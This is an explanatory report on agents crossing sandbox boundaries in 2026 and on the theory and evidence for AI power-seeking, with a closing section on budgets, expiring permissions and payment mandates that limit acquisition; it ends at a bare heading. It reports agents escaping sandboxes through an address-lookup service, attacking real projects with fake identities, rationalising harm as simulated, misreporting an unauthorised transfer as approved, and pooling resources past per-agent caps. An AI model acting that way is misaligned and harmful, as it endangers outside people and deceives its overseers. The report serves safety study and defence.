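OpenAI announced improvements to its sandboxes on 18 August. On 20 September, a model working on an information-search task got past them and sent questions to a public chatbot, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The model was supposed to have no internet access, but its sandbox could still reach a service that looks up internet addresses, and the model sent its messages through that service.

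Asking a chatbot for help is much milder than breaking into a company, and close to what a search task normally involves. It was serious because it was the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since the August improvements. The company admitted that it "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Ghosh's Tracekit Box is built to block leaks through address lookups.

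OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later and stopped running its most capable models, its second such pause in under three months. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system to look for other gaps. The pause ended on 1 October, and later that month OpenAI announced the move to an offline copy of the web.

Kahn writes that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone.

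### The UK test with the internet on

ROME's developers and OpenAI had meant to restrict their agents' internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed it in July 2026. Its agents needed to download tools to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's own systems. The institute had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

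UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test, and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

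The institute's general security monitoring noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The failure lay in granting open access without live monitoring or rules for its use, so there was no broken barrier to repair. OpenAI also points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do online.

UK AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access in a test. It is also adding finer network limits, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Some prompts in the July test had wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed, much like the impossible exercises in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so bad prompts explain only part of the behavior.

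In the test, no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's systems. People outside the institute were still at risk, because the sandbox protected only the institute.

### Anthropic's cases and the replays

Anthropic found four incidents in which a misconfigured test left its agents online despite prompts stating that they had no internet access. In the most serious (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish a malicious package. Registering required an email address, and the model first thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to pay for a number with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, then found a free email service instead. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

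At each step in that chain, the model acquired something it needed for the next, and none of those resources would have been on an allowlist written for the exercise. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Anthropic revised this view after rerunning parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real. In those reruns, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

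UK AISI found similar evidence when it rebuilt the July test as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less striking results.

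Newer models attack less often. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise they are being tested.

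Awareness of being tested could distort the figures in either direction. The replay understates how often a model would attack in reality if the model behaves well because it suspects a test, and overstates this if the model attacks only because it believes the targets are fake. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. That is mildly reassuring, but Mythos 5 also concluded that its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet.

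### The case for ordinary engineering faults

One reading of these incidents is that developers ran capable software on poorly isolated systems, with results any security engineer would expect. Each failure had an identifiable, fixable cause, such as the store's internet connection or the open address-lookup service. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

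Willison was surprised that UK AISI had no network sandbox, but found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with neither a sandbox nor the usual filters attacked real targets. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which found a way out, from the Anthropic and Meta tests, which were online by accident, and the UK test, which was online by design. Martin thinks they all lacked monitoring.

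This fits the UK test better than it fits the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and its staff traced the first to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. The staff had much of the information they needed but didn't recognise how serious it was. Alibaba Cloud's firewall also worked, although the ROME team at first misread what it had detected.

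The repairs are harder to explain on this reading, because agents got out by another route both after OpenAI fixed the store in early July and after it strengthened its sandboxes in August. Defenders of this reading can reply that the repairs were incomplete. The rebuilt store was still connected to the internet, and an ordinary security review in August might have caught the address-lookup service. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe.

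### The case for persistence

The other reading is that large systems always have some faults left, and that a capable, persistent agent will find them. The best evidence is a case in which the sandbox stayed the same and the model changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which agents had to improve the training of a small language model. The task's public instructions said to post the results on GitHub, but OpenAI had told the agent to post them only to an internal chat. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked GitHub. A newer model searched for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results publicly.

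That is only one example, but the ExploitGym runs show a similar pattern. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when their task was harder and when they had used more reasoning tokens. Transformer, a publication about AI, calls the Hugging Face attack a textbook case of misalignment because the models broke in to help achieve their assigned goal.

Training can make agents more likely to probe outside their boundaries. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

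This also means developers can reduce the behaviour. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's models compromised outside infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software that Codex customers use. The evidence doesn't support the strong version of the persistence reading, that agents will find whatever fault remains. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of them used the message board.

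Even if each agent is unlikely to escape, at least one escape may be likely across many runs. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out in each run. Over 30,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cutting the rate for each run a hundredfold would reduce this to about 3%. The ExploitGym agents weren't independent, because one that found a way out could tell the others. Sharing makes a single discovery far more damaging, so isolating agents from each other may matter almost as much as containing them.

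The two readings are compatible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents both to poor operational security and to models that rationalised their actions and accepted harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The practical disagreement for designers is over whether better engineering would be enough. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That standard is hard to meet if agents can find flaws nobody knew about.

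### Runs in which nothing happened

Companies investigate and publish failures, so these cases are weak evidence of how often boundaries hold. The ROME paper reports repeated violations but doesn't say how many training episodes had none. Mills notes that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents.

Only UK AISI and Anthropic give totals that allow even a rough rate, and the results differ enormously.

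| Runs or transcripts examined | Total | With serious unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| UK AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | none seen |
| Anthropic, first search | about 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000 because the first search covered cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, while the second covered many ordinary tasks and training records, most of which gave the agent little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. UK AISI's rates come from a hard hacking task with open internet access, and they are uncertain. With only 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent,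 but some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

The most useful total would include only runs in which the agent had both a reason to cross the boundary and a fault it could have used to do so. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 partly meet this condition. Mills reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it couldn't solve any other way. A developer would also need to know how often these attempts succeed.

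To test the engineering reading, researchers would have to run persistent agents against well-separated systems and report failed attempts as well as escapes. They would learn very little from a boundary that no agent tried to cross, such as UK AISI's virtual machines. To test the persistence reading, they would have to run older and newer models many times in the same flawed sandbox, as OpenAI did on a small scale in its GitHub example.

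Old records can supply some of the missing totals. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI has searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour that it missed at the time. But comparing results between organisations will be difficult because they may not count the same things. TechRadar reports that OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, after it disclosed another incident in which its agents took over a German wiki forum.

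## Whether agents tend to acquire more than their tasks need

Most of the agents that got past their boundaries in 2026 seem to have been looking for help with a test or task. An older, broader argument in AI safety is that capable agents will tend to gather resources whatever their task is. If that is right, designers should expect any sufficiently capable agent, not only a few badly trained ones, to acquire more than its task needs.

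### Why resources help with almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies, including a tendency to acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, energy and matter would all help it play more or better chess, and its goal would give it no reason not to take them from people. It would also resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off.

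Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because people have no drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps them with most of their other goals.

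An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to acquire more resources. Suppose it wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but Bostrom argues that the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

Bostrom's argument about resource acquisition mainly described a superintelligence that had no serious rivals and could get resources very easily. He accepted that for other agents, acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort. Today's agents are much more like those other agents.

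### Turner's results on keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the claim informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, presented at a conference in 2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

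They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. In symbols, the power of state *s* is

((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

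The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, plus some more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, then exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes right the better choice. The swap pairs every reward function that favours left with one that favours right, so at most half of the rearrangements of any reward function can favour left.

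Most reward functions, counted this way, therefore make it optimal to keep options open. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward also tends to move toward larger sets of possible end states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

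The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, a perfectly optimal policy and an environment with the right symmetry. The definition of "most" also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although a designer may be much more likely to choose some than others. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

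Seeking power can even be suboptimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

### One outcome or a hub of many

A small example shows how strong the tendency can be and how much a closed world would weaken it. Suppose an agent must choose between an action that leads to a single outcome and one that leads to a hub, from which it can pick any of *n* other outcomes. If the value of every outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, all *n* + 1 outcomes are equally likely to be the best. Since *n* of them are at the hub, the hub is the better choice with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

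With 99 outcomes at the hub, the probability is 99%. Cutting the 99 to 4 removes 96% of the agent's options there but lowers the probability only to 80%. It would fall to 50% only if a single outcome were left at the hub. On this model, a closed world has to leave very few options to change the tendency much, and a list that includes PyPI and GitHub leaves an agent with far more than four.

The hub is less likely to be the better choice if going there carries a penalty. If the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the penalty is *c*, the hub is better with probability 1 − *c* − (1 − *c*ⁿ⁺¹)/(*n* + 1).

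| Outcomes at the hub | Hub is better, no cost | Hub is better, cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | 79% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% |

A penalty equal to a fifth of the full range of values makes the largest hub less attractive by about as much as removing 95 of its 99 outcomes would.

The example also assumes that the agent might value any outcome. An agent that has to extract tables from old reports values one outcome highly and may place no value on most others. If it can produce the tables without a cloud account, the thousands of other things an account would let it do give it no reason to log in.

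### Gallow's critique

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow argues that, in a single decision with no later stages, such desires are equally likely to favour either of any two actions. If one action leaves the agent with a billion dollars and the other leaves it with a sandwich, the agent is as likely to prefer the sandwich as the money.

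Gallow also objects to the step from "this would be useful to have" to "the agent will probably pursue it". Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the time it would take is worth more than the wealth. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources.

In decisions with several stages, however, Gallow accepts that random desires create a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With 100 prizes and random desires, the first prize has a 1% chance of being the one the agent wants most, so there is a 99% chance that the agent waits on the first day. This is the same calculation as for a hub with 99 outcomes.

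But that bias needn't favour survival or resources. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Playing can lead to many more choices, so random desires tend to favour playing, even though it may well kill the agent.

Defenders of the convergence thesis can reply that money, computing power and logins matter because of what an agent can do with them later, so the relevant decisions are those with several stages, where Gallow finds a bias. This reply seems right for general-purpose resources. A rented server with an open network connection gives an agent many more choices and, unlike Russian roulette, carries no risk of leaving it with none.

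It is not settled how much such a bias would affect an agent's behavior. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may also care somewhat about their people. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### Trained models and random goals

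A more basic objection is that developers train models on tasks they have chosen, rather than drawing goals at random. The resulting agents also don't follow optimal policies for any goal. Gallow calls the point about training fair but sets it aside.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) answers the part of the objection about optimality. It calls a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to the single outcome can be rearranged in *n* ways that lead to the hub, and every rearrangement produces a different setting, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the hub as to the single outcome.

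This gives the same *n*/(*n* + 1) as before, but now as a minimum share of the settings that favour one side, and it doesn't require an optimal agent or independent values. In the hub example, each of the *n* rearrangements swaps the single outcome's value with that of a different outcome at the hub.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that behave the same way whatever their settings, as weak agents can. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of rooms. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. Better algorithms leave the room, and changing the reward can redirect them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to seek power to grow as training methods improve.

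The theorems don't resolve the part of the objection about random goals. The theorem counts all possible settings, but a developer uses only one, which may be an exception. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that the reward used in training may not describe the trained agent's goals. Turner and colleagues respond that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about designers is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's models have the tendency.

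### What agents are able to acquire

Some experiments measure only whether agents can acquire resources. *RepliBench*, a 2025 test from UK AISI, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, based on what an agent would need to do to copy itself and keep running without human help. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups and on the hardest versions of 9. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a score of 50% could mean a success rate of only about 7% per attempt.

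The models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. A later UK AISI report on seven models adds that they were good at navigating providers' websites, choosing suitably sized servers and handling cryptocurrency payments.

Agents have probably become much more capable since then. Live in the Future reports that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether agents could hack a remote computer and copy themselves onto it, and that their success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year.

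### What they take without needing it

Other experiments test whether agents are inclined to take more than they need by giving them the chance. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models administered a Linux computer. Each run had ten consecutive tasks of up to 25 turns each, and the full experiment covered 2,800 tasks. The agents could do every task without seeking power, but seeking it offered some advantage. For example, an agent setting up secure remote access could also add its own key to get back in later.

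A language model judge reviewed the records and flagged 51 tasks as cases where an agent went beyond what the task required. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before correction, the average rate for acquiring unneeded resources was 0.87%. The judge flagged every run in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, so it could at least detect obvious cases.

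Even these low rates may include mistakes that have little to do with power. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and then began the next one in the queue without instructions, guessing what it involved from the task's name. But the researchers also told the judge not to flag unnecessary administrator commands where using them was standard practice, which lowers the rates.

Threatening to terminate agents that failed too many tests did not increase power-seeking overall. The uncorrected rate was 1.0% with the threat and 2.0% without it. Power-seeking was more common when agents took longer to finish a task, rising from 1.0% when they finished within five turns to 8.7% when they took 16 to 20.

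Excess is far more common when researchers count smaller cases, such as using a more powerful tool than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switch to one after a temporary failure. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the test on eight models with 544 scenarios. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege cut these choices by as much as 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant labels had no such effect. Even with the privilege labels, most models still moved to the powerful tools, but only after trying the ordinary ones. This looks more like giving up quickly on tools that fail than a preference for power.

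Agents also read more data than their tasks need. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), all ten agents acquired data outside the scope of their tasks, at rates from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally acquired more of this data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. That fits the prediction that the tendency grows with capability, but it may also be because agents that open more files probably finish more tasks and see more data outside their scope.

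Competition may make agents more likely to acquire more than their tasks need. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes agents that share a system and have technical access to each other's resources, although each is responsible for only some of them. In one comparison, earlier-generation models went beyond their assignments in nine out of ten cases.

### Finishing the task or stockpiling

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment that can partly distinguish an agent that takes a resource to finish its task from one that seeks power for its own sake or for later use. When the resource doesn't help with the task, the first agent should leave it alone, while the second should take it anyway.

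Ten models worked on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The other shortcuts include using someone else's account to get computing time and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. Every model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

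The agents took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The counts below follow from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcut taken, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and a threat to the agent's existence | 3 |
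| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut once in 210 attempts when it was allowed but did not help with the task. This is the most direct evidence against stockpiling, because the agents could have gained the extra resource or control without breaking a rule. Blocking the official route raised the number of times agents took the shortcut from 4 to 37. Telling the agents that the stakes were critical made no difference.

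The records of individual attempts support the same reading. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 shortcuts served the task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first. In one attempt at the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

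This behaviour isn't innocent just because it serves the task. In 69 of the 83 cases, the agent had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits before it took the shortcut. Some agents also misdescribed what they had done, including one that called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users' wishes.

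The evidence mostly suggests that agents take resources to complete their tasks. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this pattern. ROME's unexplained cryptocurrency mining is the clearest exception.

The theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require agents to value power for its own sake. Omohundro's robot takes resources in order to play chess, much as GLM-5.1 took credits to keep a service running. But the theory also predicts that agents will gather general-purpose resources before they have a specific use for them, and the agents in these experiments almost never did.

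The tendency also varies widely between models. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are among the more capable models tested, took none. Capability alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the behaviour. Training may have counteracted it in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which would be consistent with Omohundro's version of the argument.

A stronger test would need much longer tasks. A reserve of money or computing power is of little use to an agent that will finish within 25 turns, so even an agent inclined to stockpile might have no reason to start. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last days or weeks. In such a test, researchers could offer the agent spare servers that its current task doesn't need but a later one might, then record whether it takes them and whether it gives them back.

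## What limits on acquisition do about power-seeking

An allowlist limits which kinds of resource an agent can acquire, but not how much of each. If a company approves a cloud provider, its agent can rent one server or a thousand without breaking the rule. Proof of origin has the same gap, because a signed program can run on any number of machines. A sandbox caps the processors and memory inside it, but not what the agent rents or stores elsewhere through a permitted connection. In the hub example, going to the hub was still usually better for an agent with only four options there, so a designer who worries about power-seeking has to limit amounts as well as kinds.

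### From servers to goodwill

An agent can easily accumulate computing power without leaving the list, since one approved machine is much like another. OpenAI saw a small example when it replayed earlier tasks to test new safeguards on a model built for long-running work. When the model found that a machine was missing, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user, then tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI found no good reason for this. A list that approved that type of machine would have allowed all of these actions, but a rule naming one machine for the task would not have.

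Money can buy most other resources, so a cap on spending also limits how much the agent can acquire in rented servers, data and paid accounts. A list of approved sellers limits acquisition much less, because the agent could buy any amount from them. But a spending cap does not limit free resources, such as the email service that Mythos 5 found in Anthropic's test.

Capping the number of credentials an agent holds does little to limit its power, because one login can grant more power than a hundred others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. A list of approved services would not have caught it, because the same provider offers both roles.

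If an agent's storage persists after its task ends, the agent can gather customer data, copies of logins and notes for later runs without leaving approved sites. Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove files the agent has put in a GitHub repository or jobs it has scheduled there.

Influence is the hardest to limit. A list of allowed sites doesn't restrict what an agent writes to people on them, so it wouldn't prevent fake identities like those Mythos 5 used. A cap on messages would reduce spam, but a single message to the right person can be enough to gain influence. An agent can also gain goodwill without scheming. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. After a month of good work, an agent may hold much wider permissions than it started with, although its user never considered whether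 it should.

### Budgets and permissions that run out

A budget directly limits how much an agent can acquire. Software outside the agent keeps a running total and refuses any purchase that would push the total over the budget. The total has to include commitments as well as past spending. If an agent has spent $30 of a $50 budget and has reserved a server for another five hours at $2 an hour, it has $10 left, not $20. The same method works for processor hours and tokens.

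Permissions can also expire. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each tool when a session starts. In tests, each token expired after 600 seconds or 50 calls, whichever came first. The system also sorts tools into five levels of risk: reading, writing, running programs, using the network and destructive actions. When it detects an attack, it restores an earlier saved state and removes access to the most dangerous level. Further detections remove more levels, until the agent can only read. After five safe actions in a row, the agent regains one level. This keeps a false alarm from crippling the agent, but an agent can easily take five harmless steps to regain access.

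Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, both without attacks and with five kinds of attack. For the simplest agent, using a DeepSeek model in non-reasoning mode, SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% of the runs that got far enough to judge. The share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell by only one percentage point. That share fell more, from 86.5% to 77.9%, for an agent with a second model criticising its actions.

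These results are weak evidence for expiring permissions. SafeHarness also filters what the agent reads and has another model judge risky calls, and the experiment tested all the defences together on simulated tools. The simplest agent could take only five steps, so it could not reach the 50-call limit. Most of the conditions also tested attacks by outsiders rather than an agent that takes too much unprompted.

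A rule against carrying anything over between tasks limits slow accumulation. Suppose an agent gets $20 for each task and spends $12. It would have $800 after 100 tasks if it kept what was left, but never more than $20 if the balance lapsed after each task. The agent could still prepay for a server that lasts a year, so whatever it buys has to expire at the end of the task as well.

Ending carry-over also helps against attackers who plant false memories. In the version of Lin and colleagues' agent that learns from experience, a fabricated conversation history still led to unsafe behaviour in about 56% of runs with SafeHarness on. But ending carry-over also erases the agent's useful memories. Voyager and the Yunjue Agent depend on keeping the tools they make, so a company that wants a similar tool library would need to inspect what the agent keeps instead of deleting everything.

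### Five hundred agents within budget

Limits on each agent can fail when agents combine their resources. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each with a budget of $20 a day, and the average agent needs $12 for its work. Together they have $4,000 a day to spare. If they can transfer it to one agent, that agent can spend an extra 200 times its own budget while every agent's account still looks normal.

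Banning transfers doesn't solve this, because each agent could rent a small server with its spare $8 and give the login to the same partner. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents had no money to pool, but many of them shared a login and left messages for one another.

A shared cap works better, and it can leave much less slack. Each agent's costs vary from day to day, but much of that variation cancels out across the group. If each agent's daily cost has a standard deviation of $5 and the costs are independent, the total has a standard deviation of $5 × √500, or about $112. A cap of $6,500 would be $500 above the average total of $6,000, a margin of more than four standard deviations. The agents would almost never run short, and the most they could usually pool would fall from $4,000 a day to about $500. If a price rise hit all the agents at once, their costs would no longer be independent, so somebody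 would have to be able to raise the cap.

The shared cap also requires the company to know which agents belong to the group. This is easy when the company runs all the agents, but hard when its agents trade with agents run by others.

### How agents pay

Payment systems for agents are spreading quickly. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard's head of product sees the arrival of personal agents such as Muse as a "turning point" for shopping by agents.

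One common payment method, x402, is named after the web's status code for "Payment Required". Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* explains the steps. When an agent requests something, such as a tool call, the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The agent's software returns a signed authorisation to pay, and the server reports the settlement. The exchange can take place without a person, which suits an agent that discovers a need mid-task.

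Many of these payments may be tiny. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports a study that counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, a blockchain, worth $44.1 million in all, or about 32 cents each. The researchers caution that such totals are weak evidence that anyone delivered a service.

When payments are this small, a limit on each one does little to control total spending. An agent that made 10,000 payments of 32 cents would spend $3,200 without exceeding a limit of $1 per payment. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out this weakness in a service that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced in August. The service's spending controls apply to single payments, not sequences, so whoever builds the agent has to limit the total. Amazon's cloud business has since added budget and time limits to its service for agent payments.

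Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records called mandates to show what an agent may buy. According to AP2's overview, ordinary payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so a shop can't easily tell what an agent's user has authorised. In an example from *Agents of Commerce*, a buyer tells an agent to get a particular model of running shoe as soon as it goes on sale, and the agent asks the buyer to approve a top price, size and colour.

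These conditions form an open mandate under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. When the agent finds the shoes, the shop signs the contents of the basket, and the agent signs a closed mandate tied to that exact basket. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Ordinary code must do these checks, because a language model might be persuaded to skip them. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

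AP2 also forbids an agent to use one open mandate for several purchases. The shopping agent is supposed to follow this rule, but AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, so it would be safer for the payment company to keep its own record of used mandates. Separate mandates also don't set an overall budget, since a user who signs 20 of them for $100 each has authorised $2,000. Version 0.2 doesn't cover passing mandates between agents, which would be useful to agents pooling their resources.

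### Identity checks by sellers of computing power

Sellers can impose limits that the agent's owner forgot or didn't want. A cloud company can ask each new customer for an identity document, a phone number and a payment card in the same name. This makes someone answerable for each server and lets the company add up what one customer rents through several accounts. Agents struggled with identity checks in RepliBench in 2025, though today's agents may do better.

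The checks work poorly when an agent uses the account of someone who has already passed them. The agent in the earlier example that borrowed a colleague's cloud password would look to the provider like a long-standing customer. An agent could also rent a little from each of ten providers, none of which would see the total unless they shared records.

Instant payment makes the problem worse, because a seller that accepts x402 may not need buyers to have accounts. The seller would then have to get proof of identity with the payment. This is practical, since Skyfire offers payment and proof of identity together. But an agent looking for anonymous computing power would go to sellers that don't require it, so identity checks limit accumulation only as well as the least careful seller applies them.

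### A partly sealed economy

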